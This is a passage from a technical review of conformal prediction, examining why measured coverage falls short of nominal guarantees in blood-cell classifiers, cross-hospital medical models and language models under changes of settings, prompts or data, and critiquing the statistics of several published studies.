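Some papers report coverage below the level that they call guaranteed. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) combined three neural networks to sort images of single blood cells into nine classes. One sentence of their results includes both "guaranteed ≥ 95.0%" and a measured coverage of 94.2%. Coverage also fell short at the nominal levels of 90% and 80%, where they measured 89.7% and 79.7%. They say in the abstract that they do not claim to have met the targets.

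Mehmood and colleagues obtained these figures from a single calibration on 1,282 images and tested on 3,205. If the images were independent, measured coverage at the 95% level would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, due more to the calibration draw than to the finite test set. A result of 94.2% is about 1.1 standard deviations below the expected value, which is unremarkable. The other two shortfalls are only about a third of a standard deviation each. The three shortfalls are also not independent, since they all come from the same calibration and test images.

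But the images are not independent. The calibration set comes from only about six patients, and the test set from 16. Two cells from one patient share a disease and often the quirks of the same stained slide, so they provide less information than two cells from different patients. How much less depends on how strongly the scores of one patient's cells are correlated, which can't be worked out from the coverage figures. If that correlation were only 0.05, for example, the 1,282 images would carry about as much information as 110 independent ones, and coverage could easily be off by two points or more. If so, 94.2% is surprisingly close to the target.

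The guarantee also does not cover this case, because the calibration images and the test image are not exchangeable. Mehmood and colleagues argue that they are, because the model never saw the calibration images during training or tuning. This ensures that the score was fixed beforehand, which is necessary, but exchangeability requires that swapping a calibration image with the test image leave the joint distribution unchanged. Here a swap would change it, because the calibration set contains around 200 other images from each calibration image's patient and none from the test image's patient.

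If we treat the patients as the exchangeable units, six are too few for a 95% guarantee. The threshold would be the ⌈7 × 0.95⌉ = 7th smallest score, but there are only six scores. The same happens at 90%.

Splitting by patient was nevertheless the right decision because it makes the test more realistic, although the theorem then gives no guarantee. If Mehmood and colleagues had shuffled individual images, exchangeability would have held by construction and average coverage would have reached 95%. But that result would have applied only to further images from the same 78 patients, which is no use to a laboratory that receives blood from new patients.

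So sampling error, including ordinary bad luck in the calibration draw, can explain the 94.2%. The assumption behind the guarantee also fails, but the 94.2% isn't evidence of that, since it could easily have occurred if the assumption had held.

The 94.2% coverage figure is also a poor measure of how often the system misleads its user. The model's top answer was right for about 99% of the test images, and none of the prediction sets contained more than one class. If only 94.2% of the sets include the correct class, around 5% of them must have been empty. The conformal step therefore brought coverage down to about 95% by withholding correct answers, and at the 80% setting it must have withheld an answer for about a fifth of the images. Mehmood and colleagues treat an empty set as a request for review by a pathologist, which is sensible, but it means that most of the "misses" are referrals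 rather than wrong answers.

They repeated the exercise on a second collection of blood-cell images, calibrating on 1,000 and testing on another 1,000. Coverage was 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4%, and their table marks the first target as missed and the other two as met. With independent images, the standard deviation at the 95% level would be about one point, so a shortfall of 0.4 says almost nothing about the method. The caption of the same table correctly states the bound for expected coverage, and then adds that 1,000 calibration images guarantee "coverage of at least 95.0%". The word "expected" has dropped out, and without it the measured 94.6% looks like a broken promise. (What happens when a hospital moves a threshold to new data without recalibrating is the subject of the next section.)

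### Anomalies within a single subject

In *SConU*, a follow-up to ConU, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from similar shortfalls. They tested eight language models on health and economics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. For each subject they took 500 questions, calibrated on half, tested on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. For some models the average miss rate exceeded the chosen error rate, and in many individual splits it was well above. Wang and colleagues call these results "significant coverage anomalies" and attribute them to outlying questions that violate exchangeability.

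This explanation can't be right for questions within one subject. A random split is equally likely to put an outlying question in the calibration half or the test half, so the questions are exchangeable even with outliers. If the average error rate really exceeded the chosen rate, the cause would have to be a programming error or a difference in how the two halves were treated.

Chance variation between splits can explain the results for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct on the health questions. With the error rate set at 10%, Wang and colleagues report an average of 10.19% misses over 100 splits and a standard deviation of 2.85 points between splits. With 250 calibration and 250 test questions, the theorem implies an average of 25/251, or 9.96%, and a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. An average over 100 splits would typically differ from 9.96% by about 0.27 points, and the reported average differs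 by 0.23.

Wang and colleagues tabulate 36 such averages, one for each combination of two models, two subjects and nine target error rates. Nine averages exceed the target, by at most 0.35 percentage points, and each of the nine is less than two standard errors from the value the theorem implies. In their chart, they also count it as an anomaly when the band of one standard deviation around the average crosses the target. But the theorem doesn't limit the error rate on any single split, and with these sample sizes more than four in ten splits should exceed a 10% target even when the guarantee holds.

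The median share of misses in the Qwen health series is 10.8%, further above 10% than chance alone would readily explain, and one of the other series varies more between splits than the formula predicts. Tied scores could produce both effects, for instance if the model gave the correct option a probability of almost zero on many questions. The theorem does not bound the median, so a median above 10% does not contradict it.

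Wang and colleagues propose a filter that compares the model's uncertainty about each new question with its uncertainty about the calibration questions, and rejects the new question if it ranks among the most uncertain. With the filter, Qwen's average miss rate on health questions fell from 10.19% to 9.38%, and they attribute this kind of improvement to removing outliers. But they set the filter's cut-off equal to the chosen error rate. At 10%, it will reject about one question in ten even if all 500 are exchangeable. Those will be the questions the model is most uncertain about, so the rest should have a lower miss rate.

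The effect isn't uniform either. For LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same health questions, the filter raised the average slightly, from 9.61% to 9.75%. Such a filter has a clearer purpose when the calibration and test questions come from different subjects, because exchangeability can fail there. Within a single subject, it amounts to abstaining on the hardest questions. That may well be good policy, but its benefits have to be weighed against the questions that go unanswered.

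## Does coverage hold when a medical model moves to another hospital?

A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model may also adopt the threshold that the developer computed on a different group of patients. Random splits of one archive can't show whether coverage will hold at the new hospital, so researchers have taken thresholds from one site and measured coverage at another. Coverage ranged from less than two percentage points below a 90% target to almost 70 points below it. Both results are compatible with the theorem, which guarantees coverage only when the calibration patients and the new patients are exchangeable.

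### What differs between two hospitals

Pathology laboratories use different stains and scanners, so images of the same tumour can differ from one laboratory to another. Hospitals also treat different mixes of patients. Statisticians call the difference covariate shift if one hospital's patients are older but patients with identical records have the same risk at both. They call it label shift if a disease is more common at one hospital but its cases look the same at both. Moving a model between hospitals usually involves both kinds of shift, along with changes that fit neither description.

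Missing data are a less obvious cause. One intensive care unit may measure lactate in every patient and another only in those who look very ill, so a missing value means something different at each. A hospital's data can also drift away from its own calibration set over the years, as it replaces a scanner or changes how it treats a disease.

### Prevalence on its own

A change in how common a disease is can lower coverage even if everything else stays the same. Suppose 10% of the patients at one hospital have a disease, and the prediction sets contain the right answer for 95% of healthy patients but only 45% of sick ones. Coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. At a second hospital, where 40% of patients have the disease, coverage is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%. At a screening clinic where 2% have it, coverage would rise to 94%, although it would still be 45% for sick patients.

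Classes can be covered even more unequally than this in real data. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of death in eICU, a database of intensive care patients from many US hospitals. One system had 89.5% coverage overall, but its sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so overall coverage could stay near 90%. In a unit where 30% of patients die, the same coverage rates for those who die and those who survive would give less than 75% overall.

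Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested label shift directly. Their networks looked for tumour in small tiles cut from microscope slides, using CAMELYON17, a collection with 50 annotated slides from five clinics. They resampled test tiles from the clinics used in training, so that the share of tumour tiles changed but the images did not. Coverage no longer met the target. (They report it as curves rather than numbers.)

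A hospital that knows its own prevalence can correct for this. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest estimating prevalence from past patient records, then resampling or weighting the calibration cases to match. In the example above, each sick calibration patient would get a weight of 40/10 = 4 and each healthy one a weight of 60/90 = 0.67. The threshold would rise because the class with poor coverage would have more weight.

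The alternative is to calibrate each class separately, as Lenhof and colleagues did for cancer drugs. If both classes have 90% coverage, any mixture of them does too, so nobody needs to know the new prevalence. This correction also makes the sets larger. When You and colleagues calibrated by predicted risk and outcome together, coverage of the patients who died rose to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients got a set containing both survival and death. Both corrections also assume that sick patients at the new hospital resemble those at the old one.

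### New scanners and cameras

That assumption is doubtful when the equipment changes. In a second test, Mehrtens and colleagues trained on three of the five clinics and applied the threshold to the other two. Coverage again fell below the target, but it recovered after they recalibrated on 1,000 tiles from the new clinics.

The recovery was predictable because this was a random-split evaluation at a different site. The restored coverage applies only to further tiles from the same slides, of which there were about 20 if the clinics contributed equally.

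In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) measured the loss of coverage for networks that grade diabetic damage to the retina from photographs, using a five-step scale. They trained and calibrated the networks on APTOS, a collection from an Indian eye hospital, and tested them on two other collections. At a nominal 90%, one network's coverage fell from 90.5% to 65.7% on IDRiD, which comes from another Indian clinic. The coverage of a different network with a different conformal score fell from 92.0% to 63.2% on Messidor-2.

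Severe disease made up about 5% of the APTOS training images and 18% of IDRiD, where the first network covered only 30% of the severe cases. The difference in prevalence does not explain the whole loss, because coverage of the other four grades together was only about 74%, also well below the target. On Messidor-2, about 4% of the images showed severe disease, much as in APTOS, and coverage was still 27 points below the target. The images themselves, or the graders' standards, must have differed as well.

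### Two shortfalls with more than one cause

The largest loss of coverage appears in Eniolade (2026), *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using the records of 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, with 60 of them set aside for calibration. The target coverage was 90%. Actual coverage was between 80% and 98% on 61 other patients from Vellore, but between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. The random forest's coverage, for example, fell from 96.7% to 20.6%.

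Eniolade calls this a stress test rather than a validation, which is fair. The Boston records are a small public sample meant for trying out software. They lacked seven of the models' 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from Vellore. Prevalence also differed, at 62.5% in Vellore and 23.7% in Boston. Eniolade considers this difference the most direct cause of the models' poor probability estimates in Boston.

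But prevalence can't explain the loss of coverage. In the Vellore test, one of the five models, naive Bayes, covered every healthy patient and all but one of the 38 with kidney disease. If it had covered each class at the same rates in Boston, its overall coverage there would have been about 99%, but it was 24.7%.

The logistic regression returned a single diagnosis for every Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them. That is the share who had the disease, so a model that called everybody diseased would get the same result. None of the five models ranked the Boston patients much better than chance, which is odd because Eniolade derived their diagnoses from creatinine, one of the models' inputs. Besides the seven missing inputs, differences in how the two databases record other inputs could be responsible. The study shows how far coverage can fall when the incoming data are badly wrong,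 but it isn't a good estimate of how much coverage falls in a typical transfer.

In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) used gene activity to sort pancreatic tumours into two subtypes that respond differently to chemotherapy. They trained and calibrated their model on 140 tumours from one cohort and tested it on 150 from another. In the new cohort, the model ranked a random tumour of one subtype above a random tumour of the other 94% of the time, compared with 96% in the old one. But coverage there was 84.7% instead of the nominal 95% when each subtype was calibrated separately, and between 78.0% and 85.3% with three other conformal procedures.

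Yasar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difference between the cohorts. Some of it would have occurred anyway, because the rarer subtype had only nine calibration cases. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration cases per class. With nine, even setting the threshold at the highest score gives average coverage of only 90% for new cases from the same cohort.

They did check whether the calibration set was too small, by enlarging it until the rarer subtype had 30 cases. Coverage at the 95% level rose to 93.3%, with 20% of the cases referred to an expert, but coverage at the 90% level was only 82.0%. If the tumours are independent, chance alone would give coverage at the 90% level a standard deviation of slightly over four points. The eight-point shortfall therefore suggests, but does not establish, a real difference between the cohorts.

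Finally, they kept the model and recalibrated it on a sample from the new cohort, which they report as 37 tumours. Coverage averaged 98.4% at the 95% level and 89.3% at the 80% level. These averages come from 20 random splits of the new cohort, so the recovery was again to be expected. The referral rates are more informative. To reach this coverage, the system had to refer the cases it couldn't decide, which were about 61% of cases at the 95% level and 7% at the 80% level.

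### A small loss in sepsis

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a much better result in a larger study, *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*. They predicted whether intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would die in hospital. They trained and calibrated their system on patients from one Boston hospital, then applied it to 10,362 patients from eICU. At the 90% level, the error rate was 10.5% in Boston and 11.8% in eICU. At the 95% level, it rose only from 5.0% to 5.2%.

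Of the 103 inputs, 93 differed significantly between the databases, and the model ranked patients less accurately in eICU. Coverage held up largely because the system more often returned both outcomes, a prediction that always includes the correct one. At the 90% level, it did this for 29.4% of patients in Boston and 38.6% in eICU. Among patients who received a single prediction, the error rate rose from 14.8% to 19.2%. A clinician who acts on single predictions would therefore see a larger decline than the coverage figures suggest.

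Yang and colleagues describe their method as "mathematically proven to be valid" and count this among its advantages for use across hospitals. The proof doesn't extend to a second database, and it doesn't strictly apply in Boston either, because they also used the calibration patients to tune the model. The small loss of coverage in eICU is a good result, but it should be presented as empirical rather than proven.

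It is also an average over many hospitals. You and colleagues show that pooling patients this way lets low coverage at one hospital cancel high coverage at another, so an individual hospital could be much further from 90%. The Boston test couldn't reveal any change over time, because Yang and colleagues split patients admitted between 2008 and 2019 at random.

What separates this loss from the severe ones? The table compares the four studies that give figures.

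| Study | Change in class frequency | Separate calibration per class | Nominal level | Coverage at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Deaths, 16.5% to 17% | Yes | 90% | 88.2% |
| Yasar and colleagues | Basal-like subtype, 43% to 51% | Yes | 95% | 84.7% |
| Hasan and colleagues (IDRiD) | Severe disease, 5% to 18% | No | 90% | 65.7% |
| Eniolade | Kidney disease, 62.5% to 23.7% | No | 90% | 20.6% to 24.7% |

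Coverage fell less in studies with stable prevalence and separate calibration, as expected under label shift. But four studies of four diseases can't isolate a cause. The sepsis system also had 3,349 calibration patients and the same kinds of measurements at both sites. Perhaps most importantly, its prediction sets grew when patients became harder to predict, whereas the logistic regression for kidney disease gave a single diagnosis for 93% of patients in Vellore and 100% in Boston.

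A model's ability to rank patients at a new hospital is a poor guide to its coverage there. The pancreatic model ranked patients almost as well at the new site as at the original one, but its coverage missed the target by ten percentage points.

### Weighting when there are no local labels

A hospital usually has plenty of patient records before it has confirmed outcomes for them. Weighted conformal prediction needs only the records from the new hospital. In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, Tuwani and Beam (2023) train a second classifier to tell whether a patient comes from the old or the new hospital. They use its output to calculate how many times as common such a patient is at the new hospital, and weight each calibration case by that number. If patients over 70 make up 20% of patients at the old hospital and 50% at the new one, each calibration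 patient over 70 counts 2.5 times and each younger one 0.625 times. The threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with the new patient's weight included in the total.

Weighted conformal prediction restores the marginal guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are correct. In practice the weights are estimated. Covariate shift also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same at both hospitals, and nobody can verify that from unlabelled records.

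Tuwani and Beam transferred models between pairs of eICU hospitals with a coverage target of 90%. Without weighting, coverage missed the target in 63% of evaluations for deaths, 78% for diagnoses and 60% for the remaining length of stay. With weighting, it missed in 5%, 27% and 10%.

Even with no shift, a system calibrated once falls below its target coverage almost half the time, so the 63% failure rate is less alarming than it looks. The size of the shortfalls is better evidence of a problem, since unweighted coverage was up to 30 points too low for some pairs. A method that falls below target in only 5% of evaluations probably covers more than it needs to. The average prediction set for death grew from 1.31 to 1.64 of the two possible outcomes, and the average interval for length of stay grew from 7.9 to 34 days, which is of little use for planning beds.

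The likely reason is that the two hospitals' patients had too little in common. The second classifier could tell them apart very well, and when that happens, a few calibration patients get most of the total weight. Weighting works best when the old hospital also treated reasonable numbers of each type of patient seen at the new one, and only the mix differs.

Yasar and colleagues also tried weighting in the pancreatic study, but coverage was 84.7% with or without it. A classifier could barely distinguish their two cohorts by the genes that define the subtypes, so the weights may have had little to correct.

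You and colleagues addressed missing data with a simpler method that needs no records from the new hospital in advance. They found the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals, and calibrated separate thresholds for patients with and without it. They judged the results for each system by whichever of the two groups had coverage further from 90%. Compared with a single threshold, the method reduced that group's distance from 90% in all six combinations of database and model, by a median of 1.9 points.

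The improvement mostly disappeared when they assessed eICU hospitals one at a time. It shrank to 0.45 points for one model and 0.04 for another. The third did 0.23 points worse with separate thresholds than with a single one, though that could be chance. Separate thresholds stop patients with and without a lactate test from sharing a cut-off that suits neither group. They can't help if patients without the test are sicker at the new hospital than at the old one, and You and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't hold under such a shift.

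### A fall in coverage as a warning

Eniolade considers the collapse in Boston useful because an operator who sees coverage drop from 97% to 22% knows immediately that the model is outside its valid domain. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) gives this idea some support. In its study of prostate biopsies, conformal prediction detected systematic differences with 49 samples from another scanner, and with only 10 from another laboratory and scanner.

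The operator can measure coverage only if someone keeps supplying correct diagnoses. Set sizes can be monitored without those diagnoses, and sometimes they are enough to reveal a problem. One of the kidney models, XGBoost, returned a single diagnosis for 97% of patients in Vellore and 47% in Boston, with empty sets for the rest, a change that any monitoring system would catch. Naive Bayes returned a single diagnosis for 100% of patients in Vellore and 99% in Boston, so nothing in its output would have shown that its coverage had fallen from 98% to 25%.

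A hospital needs more labelled cases to detect a small loss of coverage than a large one. If coverage is near 25%, a sample of ten local patients would typically include seven or eight misses. If true coverage is 90%, only about one in 600 samples of that size would include five or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, a hospital needs about 250 independent labelled cases. To detect a loss as small as the one in the sepsis study, it needs about 1,800.

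A hospital with 250 labelled cases could also use them to set its own threshold. It would have to do this again whenever its patients or equipment changed, and it might have to refer most of its cases to actually achieve the stated coverage, as in the pancreatic study.

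## Does coverage hold when a language model leaves its benchmark?

When a hospital adopts an existing threshold, new patients or equipment can reduce coverage. Coverage can fail for more reasons when a company puts a conformal filter on a language model, because several pieces of software produce each answer and its score, and the company or its suppliers may change any of them. In one test, average coverage on the same questions fell from 90% to 64% when researchers changed only the settings used to run the models.

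### What can change after calibration

The rank argument compares the score of a new case with the scores of the calibration cases. A language model's score depends on the question, but also on the model, its settings, any other text in its input, and the program that splits the answer into claims. If one of these changes, the new scores may follow a different distribution, and then the theorem no longer applies. Researchers have named most of these conditions, though seldom all in one place:

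- Users' questions. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that a drastic change of inputs can void their guarantee, and Quach and colleagues exclude distribution shift altogether.
- The model. A provider may release a new version or run the old one in a cheaper format. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, argue that researchers should report such settings as part of the experiment.
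- The prompt. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, count reordered and reworded answer options among the shifts that a model meets in use.
- Retrieved documents. Many systems first search a collection of texts and hand the model what they find, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, assume a search that always returns enough material to answer the question.
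- The claim splitter. Chen and colleagues mention a change of this program as a way to break exchangeability, along with a change of model or of the way users phrase their questions.
- Earlier turns of a conversation. Quach and colleagues exclude multi-turn dialogue from their proof.

A company can comply with the first condition and still break one of the others without noticing. A routine software update may be enough.

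### The same questions at different settings

Companies often change two settings, temperature and quantization. Temperature is the number that divides a model's raw scores before they become probabilities, and lowering it raises the probability of the most likely answer. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

Changing a model's temperature after calibration can remove the correct answer from a prediction set. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and calibration has set the cut-off at 0.25. The set contains the first two answers. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The answers are still ranked in the same order, but the second now falls below the cut-off and is left out of the set, even if it is correct.

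Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight open models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, at four temperatures and three levels of precision. They measured coverage at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, using thresholds calibrated on each of the 12 combinations in turn. On MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice benchmark from the SConU experiments, coverage was 90.2% when the threshold came from the same combination, but averaged 63.9% across the other 11 and fell to 50.8% with the worst of them. Coverage fell less on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, from 91.2% to an average of 82.7% and a low of 78.9%. On a collection of commands for mobile phones, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target.

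Nine of the 11 mismatched combinations differ in temperature from the one in use, and the other two differ only in precision. The averages therefore mostly reflect changes in temperature and don't show how much coverage a company would lose if it only quantized a model. Doula and Mühlhäuser also found no simple rule for predicting the effect on coverage, since the same mismatch lowered it for some models and raised it for others.

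This kind of shift is easy to correct when the task has a fixed list of answers. The correct answers stay the same, so the company can rerun its calibration questions at the new setting without any new labels. If it does not know which setting will be in use, it can compute a threshold for each and apply the most cautious one. In these experiments, that restored coverage to the target in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. Conformal factuality does require new labels, because a new setting produces new text with new claims that somebody has to check.

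Other text in the model's input can change the scores too. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then gave the models the same kind of questions alongside messages in which other models unanimously asserted a wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% because the models became less confident in the correct answer, so the prediction set left it out more often. A check that compares incoming questions with the calibration questions would not have detected the change, since the questions were of the same kind.

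### A threshold from another model's answers

Free text adds another difficulty because each model writes its own claims and makes its own mistakes. Mohri and Hashimoto published their annotated GPT-4 answers, which a developer using another model might want to reuse. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of doing so.

They gave open models a question together with a reference text, split the answers into claims, and filtered the claims as in conformal factuality. The questions came from FActScore (short biographies), MATH (competition math problems), and Natural Questions. For each collection, they calibrated the threshold twice, once on 50 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had annotated for GPT-4 and once on 50 randomly chosen questions answered by the model under test.

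When the filter was calibrated on the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on MATH. The simplest explanation is that the threshold was too low. For example, calibration might set the threshold at 0.55 because GPT-4's false claims mostly score below that. If a smaller model's false claims often score 0.6 or 0.7, the filter would let them through.

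Some scoring methods, small models trained to judge whether a reference text supports a claim, seemed to withstand the change. But they reached the target by deleting many more true claims, and they were reliable only for some of the models that wrote the answers. They looked robust with Qwen3-4B, while the pattern was different with Llama-3.2-3B and the very small SmolLM2-360M, so a developer could not have relied on the result for one model when choosing a scorer for another.

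The comparison supports a practical warning, but it doesn't show what caused the drop in coverage. The GPT-4 examples have human labels, whereas Chen and colleagues labelled their own data with gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The change of model and the change of labeller may both have moved the threshold, and chance may also have contributed. At a 90% target, calibration on 50 independent cases gives long-run coverage with a standard deviation of about four points even without any shift, and the GPT-4 examples are a single draw. A shortfall of a few points would therefore be weak evidence of a shift, although the larger drop on MATH is harder to explain by chance. The good result with matched calibration data is what a random split should produce.

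### False claims inserted into the answers

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the threshold unchanged and replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones written by gpt-5-nano. To make each false claim plausible, they asked a model whether it might have produced the claim itself, and had a new one written until the answer was yes.

On the biographies, with Qwen3-4B as the scorer, the share of answers free of false claims fell sharply as the insertion rate rose, and ended well below the target. It recovered only at very strict targets, because the filter then deleted most of the true claims too.

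Since one false claim makes a whole answer count as wrong, we should expect coverage to fall steeply even with a good filter. Suppose an answer has 20 claims and the filter catches each false one with 90% probability, independently of the others. It removes every false claim in 81% of cases if two are false, 59% if five are false, and 35% if ten are false. The rate falls because there are more false claims to catch, even though the filter is just as likely to catch each one.

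The experiment is best understood as a stress test for cases in which a model starts to fabricate more than it did during calibration, for example because users ask about more obscure people. The results don't estimate the error rate of a deployed system, because few systems will suddenly replace a quarter of their true claims with falsehoods selected for plausibility.

A developer can prepare for this by adding false claims to the calibration set, but has to know the future rate of false claims or overestimate it. Chen and colleagues kept the rate in the test answers at 25% and tried 10%, 25% and 50% in the calibration answers. At 10%, the results were still far below the target. At 25%, they reached it, as expected, because the calibration and test answers were again of the same kind. They also met the target at 50%. The stricter threshold leaves many more answers empty, even when the developer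 guesses the rate correctly.

### From one dataset to another

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, examines systems that answer only when their confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstain. The aim was an average error of at most 10% among the answers given. One task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in a text, where the error reflects both missed and wrongly marked names. The other was to answer factual questions.

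Kotte set the thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, using six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Two question-answering runs were not possible, leaving 16 transfers.

| Threshold set on | Applied to | Average error if the model always answers | Target violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Social media posts | 40–53% | 5 of 6 models |
| News articles | Wikipedia | 43–63% | 5 of 6 models |
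| Trivia questions | Google queries | 75–84% | 4 of 4 models |

The two systems that met the target gave almost no answers. For some of the others, the threshold barely changed the error. A 7-billion-parameter model moved from news to social media had an average error of 46% on the answers it gave, compared with 50% if it had answered everything.

The change of dataset only partly explains these large failures. At a 10% target, Kotte could certify almost none of the name-finding and question-answering systems even on the original data, because their error rates were already too high. Most of the 16 systems therefore probably had no valid guarantee to begin with. The experiment shows that a fixed threshold does not protect against errors when a model faces material it handles badly. It is weaker evidence of how much the error rate changes when a system starts with a valid guarantee.

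Saeed and colleagues ran a milder test of the same question on models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. They calibrated the models on four familiar tasks and two additional ones, then measured the error rate among answered inputs in nine shifted test sets, with three training runs each, for 27 results per model. With a threshold from Learn Then Test and a score trained to predict errors, the error rate exceeded 10% in five of the 27 results for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and in three for one with 4 billion. But the smaller model answered only 38% of the shifted inputs, and the larger one 56%.

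Ordinary conformal sets did worse. The system answered whenever the set contained exactly one option. Its error rate averaged 24.5% for the smaller model and 12.1% for the larger, and exceeded 10% in 14 and 9 of the 27 results, respectively. The comparison is a little unfair, as Saeed and colleagues acknowledge, because conformal sets control coverage, not the error rate among single-option sets. But a developer who uses the sets this way, as many would, gets the higher error rate.

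Another test removed the correct option from the list, as happens when a customer's request fits none of the available categories. No set can then contain the right answer, so coverage is zero. Under the rule based on conformal sets, the smaller model still answered about 64% of these inputs and the larger model 73%.

Saeed and colleagues prove their guarantee only for data that are exchangeable with a known calibration set. They write that no such guarantee is possible for previously unseen shifts, and for those they report only how often the systems exceeded the target.

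### Updating the threshold from feedback

If a fixed threshold goes out of date, an obvious response is to keep adjusting it. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, does this each time a correct answer becomes known. It loosens the threshold a little if the prediction set missed that answer, which tends to make the next set larger, and tightens it a little if the set contained the answer.

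With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size γ, the threshold moves by 0.9γ towards caution after a miss and by 0.1γ in the other direction after a hit. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, and the threshold can stay level only if about one case in ten is a miss. This follows from the arithmetic and needs no assumption about the data. If the threshold can move over a range of 1, the share of misses after T cases lies within 1/(γT) of the target. With γ = 0.01, that is within ten percentage points after 1,000 cases and within one point after 10,000.

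The result is useful but differs from the usual guarantee. It applies only to the share of misses over a long sequence, not to how they are distributed within it, so the system might be right for months and then wrong for a week.

The method works well under gradual change because the threshold has time to adjust, but after a sudden change the threshold lags behind. Suppose it has to move by 0.3, and half of all new cases are misses until it gets there. At γ = 0.01 it moves by an average of 0.004 per case, so the adjustment takes about 75 cases. A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the threshold fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

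Kotte tried the method under both conditions. To imitate gradual change, he calibrated on the first 60% of a dataset in its original order and tested on the rest. With a fixed threshold, 15 of 25 systems violated their target, and with adaptive updates only one did. In a related test, he made difficult examples up to three times as common. The share of violations rose from 8% to 56% with the fixed threshold but stayed below 12% with the adaptive one. In transfers between datasets, however, 14 of 16 violated the target with adaptive updates, the same number as with fixed thresholds. The count was 14 at each of the seven step sizes Kotte tried.

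He attributes this to an unattainable target. When a model gets at least 40% of the material wrong, no threshold can bring the error down to 10% unless the system abstains on a large share of its inputs. Under gradual change, more of the systems could still reach the target, and small corrections could keep them there.

A second reason is that the method counts an abstention as a case without an error. Even if the updates work perfectly, at any step size, they limit only the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer, not the share of answers that are wrong. If 10% of inputs receive a wrong answer and the system answers only half of its inputs, then 20% of its answers are wrong.

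Kotte's update formula raises a more basic doubt. It lowers the confidence required for an answer after an error and raises it after a correct answer or an abstention, which is the wrong way round. Errors let more answers through, which leads to more errors, while abstentions lead to more abstentions, so the threshold should move to one end of its range. The published results fit this pattern. In eight of the 14 failed transfers, the adaptive system abstained on 10% of inputs or less although it kept making errors, and in three others it abstained on 75% or more. With the direction reversed, the updates would probably still have missed the target among the answers given, for the reason in the previous paragraph. But they should have kept wrong answers to about 10% of all inputs, and the published rate was higher than that in 11 of the 16 transfers.

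This makes the successes under gradual change hard to interpret as well. They come from what Kotte calls the original run, before he corrected the rule for choosing thresholds and recomputed his main results. The successes are also violation rates, which a system can keep low by abstaining on nearly everything. His experiments are therefore weak evidence for or against adaptive conformal inference.

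The operator of a chatbot rarely learns whether an answer was true, whereas a hospital usually learns eventually whether a patient had the disease. Kotte proves that if a system receives feedback only on the questions it answers, no procedure can guarantee the error rate among its answers under arbitrary shifts, except by never answering. On the same 16 transfers, he also tested a monitor that receives the outcome for every input, including those on which the system abstained. It abstained whenever it could not certify the target, and it did not violate the target in any of the transfers. Where the target was attainable, it still answered 65% to 97% of inputs. But someone has to determine all those outcomes, and a company that could check every answer as it came in would have less need for a conformal filter.

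### Guarantees that allow for a shift

Another approach still proves a coverage guarantee, but a weaker one. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) was an early application of this approach to text generation. Its prediction sets contain possible next tokens, the words or word fragments from which a model builds its text. At each step, the method looks up similar passages in the calibration data and gives the most similar ones the most weight. The guaranteed coverage is the nominal level minus a penalty that grows with the difference between the calibration passages and the new one.

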